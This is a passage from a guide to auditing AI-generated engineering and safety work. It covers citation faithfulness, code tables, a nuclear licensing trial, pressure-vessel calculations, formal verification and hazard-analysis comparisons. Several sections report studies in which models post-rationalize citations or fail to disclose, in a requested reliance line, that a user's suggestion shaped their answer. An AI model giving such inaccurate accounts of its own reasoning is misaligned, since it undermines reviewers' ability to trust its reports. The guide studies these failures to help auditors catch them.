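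In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 70.8% of the sampled sentences from the note-taking agent had one of these errors, compared with 30.9% of those from the writing agent, which produced the final report. Yet the writing agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the reports. About 31% of its errors were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with raw extracts from the sources and told the writing agent to avoid uncited information, citation recall rose by about five percentage points.

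Summaries of a source can also mislead the checker. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for claims that match a compressed version of a source but lack support in the original. A summary of a design clause might drop an exception, and a claim that ignores the exception would still match the summary. The checker should compare the claim with the original clause and any notes and definitions that qualify it.

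Automated checks make mistakes too. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences, and their software gave the same label for 76% of them. The people did not always agree at first, so some of the sentences were probably hard to label. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* recommends automated checks for sorting claims, and human judgement with written criteria for high-stakes work. In a design office, software could look for likely problems across a whole package while an engineer opens the source for every claim that could affect safety.

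### Tables in building codes

Engineering codes put many requirements in tables, which models have handled less well than ordinary text. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the nine models averaged 45% on multiple-choice questions about the content of code tables, where guessing would give 25%.

One example in the paper is a question about the minimum thickness of concrete covering the steel in a beam, given certain environmental conditions and a low grade of concrete. The table gives 35 mm, but a note underneath adds 5 mm for concrete of grade C25 or lower, so the answer is 40 mm. A model without the table answered 30 mm. A model that quoted the table but missed the note would have answered 35 mm, with a citation that looked correct.

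When experts described the relevant table entries in words and added them to the prompt, the average score rose from 45% to 99%. Automatic conversion of the tables into HTML raised it to only 73%. The conversion often failed on complicated layouts, such as cells that span several rows. The 99% is generous because the experts had already found the right entries, which in practice a person or program must do first. The auditor should compare the retrieved version of a table with the published page.

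Checking whether a whole design complied with a code was harder. The models had to choose the reason for a violation from four options, and scored between 8% and 52%. In another example, a model gave the correct earthquake intensity for a district of Wuhan when asked directly, but a different value when it wrote a longer design report. So a correct answer to a short question doesn't show that the model will state the same fact correctly in a long document.

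The models in these tests included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones would probably do better. Results for Chinese codes may also differ from those elsewhere. *Evaluating LLM Accuracy in Referencing Danish Building Regulations* (Lauritzen, Gade and Fauth, 2025) covers another country's rules, and a design office could run a small test of this kind on the codes it uses.

### The Idaho National Laboratory study

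The use of AI in nuclear licensing is disputed. A trial at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, shows in detail how AI's references can fail. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used AI to draft the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which describes a nuclear facility, its hazards and its safety systems. The facility was DOME, which is designed for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, and the reactor was a hypothetical gas-cooled design.

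The main tool was an unfinished Microsoft program that retrieved passages from the laboratory's design documents and used GPT-4o to write from them. For one section, on the facility's major structures, the researchers gave the same prompt to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored the three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | Microsoft tool | ChatGPT | Claude |
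|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The clearest factual error was in the total leakage limit for the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 psig. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, nearly twice the limit, and no source document contained that figure. Both chatbots gave the correct value. The Microsoft tool gave the correct units and test pressure, so a reader would have little reason to doubt its figure without opening the design document.

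The traceability scores reflect how precisely each system identified its sources. Claude gave a document and section number for each piece of technical information. ChatGPT provided a list of references but did not connect individual statements to sections, and the Microsoft tool named documents in the text without a full list. ChatGPT scored 5 for its facts but 2 for traceability, because a checker would have had to search entire documents to confirm its correct statements. The report's examples for the traceability score concern the precision of the references, so a 5 for traceability does not mean that every cited section supported its claim.

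The report praises a passage from Claude for its technical detail but does not comment on an apparent inconsistency in it. The passage describes a reactor protection system with 2-out-of-4 voting, in which the reactor shuts down if any two of four channels detect a problem. It then describes three independent channels, named A, B and C. The fourth channel may be somewhere else, the design documents may be inconsistent, or the model may have combined details that do not belong together. If the source contains both statements, each would pass a citation check. The auditor would find the problem only by comparing the statements and asking the designers how many channels there are.

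Sinha Roy and colleagues also varied the settings of the Microsoft tool one at a time, including the minimum relevance a passage must have before the tool gives it to the model. At the normal setting of 80%, the text followed the expected outline and included specific details. At 20%, it added plausible but generic features of nuclear plants, such as decontamination facilities and a secondary control centre, without a clear basis in the project's documents. At 100%, it stayed closer to the sources but left out useful details, including the wind and snow loads. Most settings had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences, but they are still a good reason to save the retrieval settings with the analysis.

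Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found safety features that the design did not use, including boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which came from other types of reactor. The chapter also listed the power as 600 megawatts, 30 times the most that DOME can host. The reviewers suspected that the model had generalised from larger gas-cooled reactors. Citing a real document about one of those reactors would not have fixed this, because the document would not apply to this design.

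The draft also lacked many of the parameters that the reviewers expected to see, because the software that prepared the documents for retrieval could not read images or tables. Other values were missing because the reactor was hypothetical and they did not exist yet. Despite these problems, the reviewers estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the time of writing the chapter by hand, though nobody measured the saving.

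The scores are only a rough guide, since they are qualitative and the comparison covers a single section. GPT-4o was also much older than the other two models, so the results reflect the model's age more than Microsoft's approach. The researchers had no finished chapter to compare against because no example of the new format had been published. The individual errors are more useful to an auditor than the averages, because each shows a specific way a well-written passage can depart from its source.

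### Whether the output used the source

A citation can be accurate and applicable even if the model did not use it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the question of Germany's capital. A model may have learned in training that the answer is Berlin. It writes that answer, then finds a retrieved document that contains the same answer and cites it. The citation supports the answer but misrepresents where the answer came from. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and defines a faithful citation as one to a document that the model received, that supports the statement, and that causally affected it.

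Some software adds or changes citations after the model has finished. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that looks for a better passage when the cited one does not support a claim. The checker moves the citation to the better passage if it finds one and otherwise marks the citation as unverified. This makes the document easier to check, but the new citation shows only what the checker found, so the record should keep the original citations as well.

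To test whether Command R+, a model from 2024, chooses citations by matching words, Wallat and colleagues added a few words from its answer to a different document and asked the question again. When that document was relevant and the model had not cited it before, the model now cited it in 57% of cases.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and better controls. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then appended four words from the answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. A reader who opened the plot summary would find the words there and might accept the citation.

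The model followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions with extra training to find correct answers did no better. These rates come from one small model and its variants. After the change, the plot summary does contain the words of the claim, so a model instructed to answer from the passages could just be following its instructions when it cites that summary. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

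A more direct test removes or alters the cited passage and checks whether the answer changes. In *OmniTrace* (2026), researchers hid the document passages that a model called Qwen2.5-Omni had cited. Hiding the same number of passages chosen by a separate attribution method affected the output 1.7 times as much. In 32 of the 120 responses about audio recordings that included a time span, the model copied the example span from its prompt. An office that puts a sample clause number in its prompt template should check whether that number keeps appearing in the answers.

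*EviScope* (2026) organises such tests by asking the same question with the supporting passage present, with it removed, with distracting material added, and with contradictory evidence. For the vessel, the model should cite UG-27 when the clause is present, report that the source is missing when it is removed, respond the same way when an irrelevant clause about vessel heads is added, and give a warning when two passages conflict.

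Asking the model what it used is not a reliable alternative. *Did the Model Use That?* tested this in October 2026 on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompts included a suggestion from the user and told the model to end with a line naming the information it had relied on. Nearly every response contained a readable line, so formatting problems do not explain some models' low scores. When the suggestion had influenced the answer, the leading models mentioned it outside that line in at most 3% of cases.

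How the auditor applies these tests to the vessel depends on the saved record. If no passage from the code was in the input, the model wrote the clause number from memory, and the citation cannot be faithful under the definition by Wallat and colleagues. The formula may still be right, and looking it up settles that. If the software did retrieve UG-27, removing it may not reveal much, because a current model probably knows such a common formula anyway. Altering it is more informative. In a separate copy of the document store, the auditor could change the formula to:

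t = 1.2PR / (SE − 0.6P)

With the model's other values, the altered formula gives a thickness of 8.77 mm instead of 7.31 mm. A model that relies on the passage should report 8.77 mm or point out that the formula looks wrong. If it repeatedly reports 7.31 mm and cites the altered passage without comment, it is taking the formula from somewhere else.

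## Check the calculations and the steps between premises and conclusion

During the source check, the auditor found that the vessel formula applies but the joint efficiency of 1.0 does not. The auditor now calculates how the correct value changes the plate thickness and checks whether the rest of the reasoning holds.

*PhysMaster* (2025), a paper on an AI system for physics research, distinguishes conceptual errors from analytical ones. A conceptual error is a wrong law, assumption or boundary condition, such as assuming a support that a beam doesn't have. An analytical error is a mistake in algebra, units or code made after choosing the right physics. The vessel calculation contains a wrong assumption but correct arithmetic, so repeating the arithmetic will give 7.31 mm again and won't reveal the error.

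### The order of work

Six checks cover most calculations. They run roughly from the quickest to the slowest, and an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Do the units and dimensions agree?
2. Is each formula within its range of validity?
3. What result does trusted software give?
4. Does a different method give nearly the same result?
5. How far does the result move when uncertain inputs change?
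6. Does the conclusion follow from the result?

In the vessel formula, MPa times millimetres divided by MPa gives millimetres, so the dimensions agree. This rules out only a few mistakes. A model that used the inside diameter of 1,000 mm instead of the radius would also get an answer in millimetres (14.62 mm), and an error in the joint efficiency would not change the units because it has none.

The range of validity depends partly on E, so the auditor recalculates that range. With E at 0.85, the pressure limit of 0.385SE falls from 53.1 to 45.2 MPa, still far above 2 MPa. In other cases, a formula can be used outside its range of validity. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. One problem was set in four dimensions, but two of the weaker agents found a relevant paper and used its formulas, which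 hold only in five.

To recalculate, the auditor enters the values from the specification, not the model's text, into a spreadsheet or vessel design program. The joint efficiency E comes from UW-12. For a butt joint welded from both sides, it is 1.0 with full radiography, 0.85 with spot radiography and 0.70 with none.

| Radiography | E | Required thickness | Pressure that 8 mm plate can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
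| Full | 1.0 | 7.31 mm | 2.19 MPa |
| Spot | 0.85 | 8.61 mm | 1.86 MPa |
| None | 0.70 | 10.48 mm | 1.53 MPa |

The specification requires spot radiography, so the 8 mm plate fails. The last column comes from solving the same formula for P, which makes the shortfall easier for the engineer to judge. The plate can carry about 7% less than the design pressure. The auditor also has to confirm the type of joint, because a less favourable one would lower E further.

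A second method should start from different reasoning. The code also has a formula based on the outside radius, t = PR₀ / (SE + 0.4P), and with R₀ = 508.61 mm it gives 8.61 mm again. But this is the UG-27 formula rearranged, as one can see by replacing R₀ with R + t, so the two have to agree. Lamé's equation for thick cylinders is a better test because it comes from the theory of elasticity. It gives the hoop stress at the inner surface as:

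stress = P(R₀² + R²) / (R₀² − R²)

Setting the stress equal to SE, which is 117.3 MPa, gives a thickness of 8.60 mm. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence for the formula but not for the inputs. If the auditor had kept E at 1.0, the methods would have agreed just as closely, giving 7.30 and 7.31 mm.

The sensitivity check shows which inputs matter. If E were 1.0, raising the pressure by 5% would increase the required thickness to 7.68 mm, and lowering the allowable stress by 5% would increase it to 7.70 mm. The 8 mm plate would be thick enough for either change alone, but both together would require 8.09 mm, so it helps to vary inputs in combination as well as one at a time. The auditor can also work backwards from the conclusion. The 8 mm plate is thick enough only if E is at least 0.915, and spot radiography does not allow a value that high. Whether the design passes therefore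 depends on one assumption, the value of E, for which the model gave no source.

The conclusion therefore no longer follows. The engineer could choose 10 mm plate, which is thick enough with spot radiography but not without any radiography, or keep the 8 mm plate and pay for full radiography. Either would be a design decision, and the model was not authorized to make it by writing 1.0 without comment.

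### Calculations that a program runs

When a model writes a number straight into its text, an auditor has no way of knowing whether it calculated the number or recalled it. The problem largely disappears if the model writes a short program and a computer runs it:

```
P = 2.0      # MPa, from the prompt
R = 500.0    # mm, from the prompt
S = 138.0    # MPa, from the prompt
E = 1.0      # no source
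t = P * R / (S * E - 0.6 * P)
```

Each input now has its own line, which the auditor can compare with the specification. The auditor can change E and rerun the program in seconds. If a package contains 300 shells that all use this function, the auditor has to check the formula only once but still has to check the inputs for every shell.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, measured the benefit on simple beams. They asked Llama-3.3 70B, a model from 2024, for the forces at the supports of two 10 m beams, one supported at both ends and the other at one end and the middle, so that half of it hung free. They applied four kinds of load to each beam in turn, moved the loads along in 1 m steps, and had the model answer every version 500 times.

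On the beam with a support at each end, the model was right 87% of the time for a single point load and 73% to 76% for combined loads. On the overhanging beam, accuracy fell below 10% for some positions of a point load combined with a load along the full length. The model made both analytical and conceptual mistakes. In one answer, it set up the right equations but made an algebra error. In another, it divided a load equally between the two supports, although the load was directly over one of them.

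Liu and colleagues then had the same model write code for OpenSeesPy, a structural analysis library, and ran the code automatically. Accuracy rose above 99% on all eight problems. Much of the improvement came from the prompt, which included a complete worked example. When the researchers removed that example, every run failed on three additional problems. Newer models probably need less help.

The few remaining errors were in the description of the beam, which OpenSeesPy then solved correctly as described. Sometimes the model added a support at the free end, and sometimes it applied a load from 0 to 2 m that should have run from 1 to 2 m.

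A common check is that the support forces add up to the total load. This catches the stretched load if the auditor takes the total from the specification. A 10 kN point load and 10 kN/m over 1 m make 20 kN, while the forces in the faulty analysis add up to 30 kN. The check doesn't catch the extra support. With a 10 kN load at the free end, the correct forces are 20 kN upwards at the middle support and 10 kN downwards at the left end. If the model wrongly adds a support under the load, that support carries all 10 kN and the others carry nothing. Both sets of forces add up to 10 kN. The extra support would be easy to see in a drawing of the analysed beam, which Liu and colleagues' agent also produces.

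### Code that runs on the wrong model of a building

A model has many more chances to make mistakes when it analyses a whole building. In *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models 128 descriptions of buildings and asked for OpenSeesPy code to analyse each one. They tested whether the code ran and met engineering requirements, and whether the building's natural period (the time it takes to sway back and forth once) was close to the expected value.

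Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results of the 16 models in the main comparison. Given five attempts, it had a 79% chance of producing at least one program that ran, but only a 19% chance of producing one that passed both engineering tests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 76% and 5%. Newer models have replaced both. The expected periods also came from approximate empirical formulas, so some of the failed programs may have been acceptable. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat a successful run as evidence of a sound analysis.

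Jiang and colleagues also trained their own model, with rewards based partly on the natural period. A program within 10% of the expected period earned the full score of 1 for this part, but any program that ran and reported a period earned at least 0.7, however far off it was. An office that tests models with a similar scale should look at the share of results within tolerance, because the average score could be fairly high even if most of the periods were wrong.

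An auditor of a building analysis can estimate the building's period by hand and compare the total weight with the drawings. Either of these quick checks can reveal a missing floor or a wrong unit. The auditor still has to check the loads, the supports and the choice of model, for example whether a connection modeled as rigid can actually rotate.

### An engineer, an agent and verified tools

In industry the calculations often run on software that a company has already verified, and the language model only prepares the inputs. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tried this at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to repeat a strength analysis of the structure behind an engine's turbine after a neighbouring part changed. It read the company's written method, adapted the new load data and called the company's tools.

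The load data differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

- the file had a different format;
- the values were in imperial units instead of SI units;
- some points in the structural model had new names;
- the customer wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04.

A conventional script would stop at the new format, and the new names would make a later simulation fail, so someone would notice both. The units and the factor are more dangerous because the software would run normally and return wrong forces, and a result that is 4% too low looks reasonable.

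The agent handled all four differences correctly in each of ten independent runs, and a company expert checked the logs and results by hand. In a variant of the task with instructions to stop if the data did not match the written method, the agent stopped every time. Two engineers also supervised the agent on the first part of the task and ended up with the same output. One approved a plan and inspected the finished files, while the other asked for one step at a time and checked each result before continuing.

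Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that succeeds only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of achieving them. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use a scale from aerospace materials testing that requires 29 consecutive successes to show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 to show at least 99%. They recommend at least ten runs before deployment, and more for critical tasks.

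These figures also apply only to the case the researchers repeated. All ten runs had the same four differences, and the researchers had already corrected faulty tool settings, resolved contradictory instructions in the company's documents and moved to larger models. An office should therefore test its own tasks, and repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or written method changes.

### Reasoning that a script can audit

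A script can check parts of the written reasoning too, if the model writes it in a fixed format. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to write its reasoning as named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. The format looks like Python, but it isn't run as code. The researchers then wrote short scripts that look for missing or inconsistent steps.

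In one test, two scripts checked a model's calculations of medical scores, which give a patient points under a list of rules. The first checked whether the model had evaluated each rule once. It had not in 14% of cases, and the final score was correct in only 21% of those, compared with 47% of the cases that passed. The second checked whether the points added up. They did not in 20% of cases, and the final score was correct in 26% of those, compared with 48% of the rest.

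Accuracy was below 50% even among the cases that passed, so these scripts can flag suspicious work but can't certify that it is correct. They can also raise needless alarms. On a set of medical formulas, 49% of cases failed a check for exact arithmetic, yet their final answers were right about as often as those of the other cases (84% and 83%). The answers only had to be within a tolerance, while the script required exact equality. A script for the vessel should therefore accept 7.31 mm for 7.3099 mm.

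Leng and colleagues also tried a statistical audit that needs no handwritten checks and flags cases where the sequence of steps is unusual for the task. On the formulas, answers were correct in 97% of the third of cases with the most typical sequences, compared with 72% of the least typical third. But with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based scores, cases with typical sequences were correct slightly less often, so an office would have to check that the method helps on its own work.

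For the vessel, the required steps might be to read the inputs, look up each code value with its clause number, check the range of validity, calculate the thickness and choose a plate. A script that checks for these steps would reject the model's calculation because E appears without a look-up. However, it would accept a calculation that looked up the wrong row of UW-12, and it could not establish that the model reached 8 mm by these steps.

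### Turning code requirements into programs

An office can also turn the requirements of a design code into programs that check every design the same way. A language model can write these programs, but it isn't needed to run them. An engineer can read the programs, and they always give the same result for the same design.

In *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions*, Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann (2026) tested how well an agent based on the model GLM-4.7 could write programs that check buildings against rules. They gave the agent the text of 16 rules, such as the minimum depth of stair treads, along with digital models of buildings and lists of the elements that broke each rule. The agent wrote a program for each rule, tried it on four buildings and revised it after feedback on its results for four others. The researchers then ran the finished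 programs on four buildings that had not been used to develop them.

They scored the programs with F1, which combines the share of flagged elements that break the rule with the share of rule-breaking elements that the program flags. A perfect program scores 1. The average was 0.55 on the training buildings and 0.40 on the new ones. On the new buildings, six programs scored 0 and four scored 1, including one that checks whether doors and windows are on the same floor as their walls.

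The program for slab thickness was perfect on the training buildings but missed all three faulty slabs in the new ones, because a building model stored the thickness under the German word "Dicke". In another case, a stair riser had a recorded height of 0.55 m when the true maximum was 0.18 m. The programs for checking space around doors failed because they replaced the actual shapes with rough boxes or a few sample points.

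Some of the errors may not be the agent's, because the lists of faulty elements came from Solibri, a commercial checking program that may interpret a rule differently from the written text. But missing properties are a general problem, and the safest response is to make a checking program report "cannot decide" when it doesn't find the data it needs. Otherwise it raises no alarm, just as it would if the element complied.

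Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, trained a model to translate building regulations into outlines of such programs. The second stage of training reduced false positives and brought the outlines up to 41% closer to reference versions, measured by how many pieces of text would have to change to match them. This measure is limited because writing "less than" where the regulation requires "more than" changes very little text but reverses the rule.

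Test cases with known answers check a program more directly. For the vessel, the program should accept 8 mm plate with full radiography, reject it with spot radiography, and, if the specification doesn't state the level of radiography, report the result as undetermined.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every case within stated limits, while tests cover only the cases someone thinks to try. The proof's logical steps are written in a language that lets a program called a proof checker verify each one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this a good use of language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. It therefore doesn't matter how the model found the proof, and nobody has to trust its explanation.

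Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification firm. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into precise specifications and proved that the compiled programs satisfied them. It also found and repaired hundreds of bugs.

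The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No person could read them all, but a proof checker called Rocq verified them, so people need to read the specification but not the proofs.

The specifications in this project mostly cover crashes and memory errors, for inputs of up to 64 MB. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* also reports that the results apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a simulated Linux environment. A library for unpacking compressed files could meet a specification about crashes and memory errors and still return the wrong contents. For the compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved agreement with the format's published standard, which is a stronger result because it concerns the code's output.

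Specifications can be wrong even when every proof is valid. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the definitions its proofs assumed, which made one theorem weaker than intended. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs first proved a property of a simplified model of its account-balance checks, and needed another proof to show that the actual code matched the model. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

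Writing down the rule that the work must satisfy also helps with less formal reviews. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known software bugs, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out for itself what the code was supposed to do, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that the code violated. An engineer who asks a model to check a calculation should therefore state the requirement, such as "E must match the joint type and radiography in UW-12", instead of only asking whether the calculation is right.

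A proof could establish that the vessel program returns the UG-27 thickness for every permitted set of inputs, but it would not show whether the joint efficiency E should be 1.0 or 0.85.

### When the model and the checker disagree

When a model and a checker get different results, the checker may be the one who is wrong. In a study by Chandra and colleagues, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 physics problems. The researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that the agent's answers were right.

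The problems had definite answers and called for known techniques, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a model would choose loads or assumptions for a real plant. The researchers graded only the final numbers, so some of the steps may have been unsound. Still, a current model can be more reliable than the reference solution on a well-defined calculation, and an auditor who changes the model's number without investigating may introduce an error.

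Sometimes two answers differ and neither is wrong. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and changed the marking to accept the agents' choices. In vessel design, one person may give the minimum thickness and another the thickness of the plate to order. Automated graders also make mistakes. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reports that a reviewer model marked correct work as wrong, often because it had not followed its instructions properly.

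The best way to resolve a disagreement is to find the first line where the two calculations differ. The auditor compares the question, the conventions and the inputs, then the intermediate results in order. The ratio between the answers can shorten the search. A factor of 2 suggests that someone confused radius and diameter, and a factor of about 4.45 suggests that someone confused pounds-force and newtons. For the vessel, 8.61 divided by 7.31 is 1.18, almost exactly 1 divided by the joint efficiency of 0.85, so the two calculations probably treat joint efficiency differently.

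Once the auditor has found the difference, they can resolve it using the specification and UW-12. If the methods differed instead, someone would need a third calculation that doesn't use the disputed step. Averaging the results would be wrong in either case. The average of 7.31 and 8.61 mm is 7.96 mm, which would make the 8 mm plate look acceptable. The record should include both results, the cause of the difference and the evidence that resolved it. The claim remains unresolved until someone finds the cause, even if the checker is more senior than anyone who disagrees.

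## Look for hazards and assumptions the justification leaves out

Suppose the engineer corrects the joint efficiency to 0.85 and chooses 10 mm plate. Every line of the vessel calculation is now true, but the calculation leaves out repeated loading. If the plant empties and refills the vessel fifty times a day, a weld can crack at a stress that the steel would carry safely under steady pressure. A checker who goes through the calculation claim by claim would find no errors, because none of the claims are about repeated loading.

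Every entry in a hazard list may be true while the worst hazard is missing. Chen and Fleming (2026) point out in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* that checks on a finished answer can catch wrong statements but not missing ones. To find omissions, the auditor needs something outside the answer to compare it with.

Paragraph UG-22 of the code lists the loadings a designer must consider for the vessel, including cyclic loads, wind and the weight of the contents. Going down that list also reveals unstated assumptions, such as that the 2 MPa already includes the pressure from the liquid's weight. If the vessel is 5 m tall and full of water, the pressure at the bottom is about 0.05 MPa higher than at the top, and the required thickness rises from 8.61 to 8.83 mm. The 10 mm plate is still thick enough, but a plate with less margin might not be.

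### Methods that force coverage

Hazards rarely come with a ready-made list, so engineers search for them systematically. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), as *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it, the analyst considers each component failure and predicts its impact. In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the intended design and asks what each deviation could cause. STPA starts from control actions. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), this helps analysts find accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly.

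The choice of method affects what an auditor can find. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) discusses the 2005 refinery explosion at Texas City, where the operators had inadequate procedures and a control board that did not give them accurate information. Even a long, accurate list of failed devices could omit both problems.

An auditor can use guide words as a checklist for a model's list of hazards, such as one an engineer requested for a vessel in service. The auditor writes down the deviations the guide words suggest before reading the model's list, then looks for an entry that covers each one.

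| Guide word | Possible cause | In the model's list? |
|---|---|---|
| More pressure | A fire heats the vessel. | Yes |
| More pressure | Someone leaves a valve closed below the relief valve. | No |
| Less pressure | Steam condenses after cleaning and leaves a vacuum. | No |
| More level | Liquid fills the vessel and enters the relief line. | Yes |
| Reverse flow | The contents flow back into the feed line. | Yes |

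If a gap is harmless, someone has to write down why. One entry per guide word isn't enough. If "more pressure" had only one row, an entry for the fire would leave out the closed valve.

The four STPA categories work the same way. For the control action "close the feed valve when the pressure is high", the controller might fail to close the valve, close it too late, or reopen it too soon. Closing it could itself be dangerous if the feed also cools the vessel. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that analysts do not consider at this stage whether a safeguard exists. An auditor should therefore flag a missing entry even if the plant has an alarm.

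Software can enforce this coverage. Tetteh and colleagues analysed the hazards of a tool they had built, which creates a blank slot for every combination of controller, control action and category. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. But the model also lists the controllers and their actions, and if it omits a controller, the tool creates no slots for it.

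Given the same instructions, the models listed very different numbers of unsafe control actions. Across an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o averaged 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. These counts don't show which hazards were missing or how many entries were useful. For eight entries, another model's response broke off and the tool recorded "not applicable". An auditor should read "not applicable" entries too, since some may be software failures rather than judgements about the system being analysed.

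### Computing recall against an expert list

Recall measures how much of a reference list the model found. Suppose experts list ten hazards for the vessel. The model lists nine, six of which are on the experts' list, so its recall is 60%.

- Recall is 6 / 10, or 60%.
- Precision is 6 / 9, or 67%.

The experts then look at the model's other three entries. Two are false hazards because they describe a cooling jacket that the vessel doesn't have. The third is that the supports may not carry the weight of the water during a pressure test, which is a real hazard the experts had overlooked. Adding it brings the list to eleven hazards, of which the model found seven (64%) and the experts ten (91%).

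Even the longer list may be incomplete. A method from wildlife surveys gives a rough estimate of the total by multiplying the number of real hazards on one list by the number on the other, then dividing by the number that appear on both. Here that is 10 × 7 / 6, or about 12, which suggests that one hazard is on neither list. The method assumes the lists are independent, but people and models both tend to find the obvious hazards, so the true total is probably higher.

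Recall also depends on what counts as a match. If the model writes "relief system fails" and the experts write "closed valve below the relief valve", a lenient grader might count that as a match, even though an engineer who read only the model's entry might never check the valve. Recall weights every item equally, as the citation scores do, so it makes sense to report it separately for hazards that could kill someone, such as the closed valve.

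### What comparisons with experts have found

In several recent comparisons, models wrote analyses that resembled expert work but contained serious errors. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping and instrumentation diagram. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity (F1) to an expert's worksheet. Yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, and most of their proposed safeguards were procedures. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a hazard list is sound. The share of valid scenarios is more useful, but it doesn't account for hazards the models missed.

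*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger reference set of 3,000 cases from car industry projects. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses, and two engineers later reviewed each case. In every case, a vehicle produces drive force when it should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received details of the driving situation and three worked examples, then described the hazardous event and the people at risk and rated the danger.

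A language model graded the descriptions against the experts' versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model tested scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the causal chain and its context was 0.20. The models often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or surrounding traffic. The low scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models generally did well at describing hazardous events.

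In one example, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead. The printed scenario gives the distance but not the slope, so only the missing distance is clearly the model's error.

The models' ratings were worse. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate how often a situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. A table converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. The best model's F1 score, averaged so each level counted equally, was 0.261. A few fixed rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

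For an auditor, the most worrying error is a dangerous case that the model rates as QM. The models made this error in 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C, and in 41.0% when prompted to write out their reasoning first. Overall accuracy also rose with that prompt for at least six of the nine models, probably because QM is a common rating in the data. An office that measured only accuracy could therefore choose the prompt that leads models to miss more hazards.

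Models also erred by rating too strictly. One assigned D, the strictest level, to a case that experts had rated B, because it didn't account for the fact that the car was already slowing down and had 33 m to stop. The study covers only one malfunction. It also supplies the scenario each time, so it doesn't test whether a model would identify the scenario unprompted.

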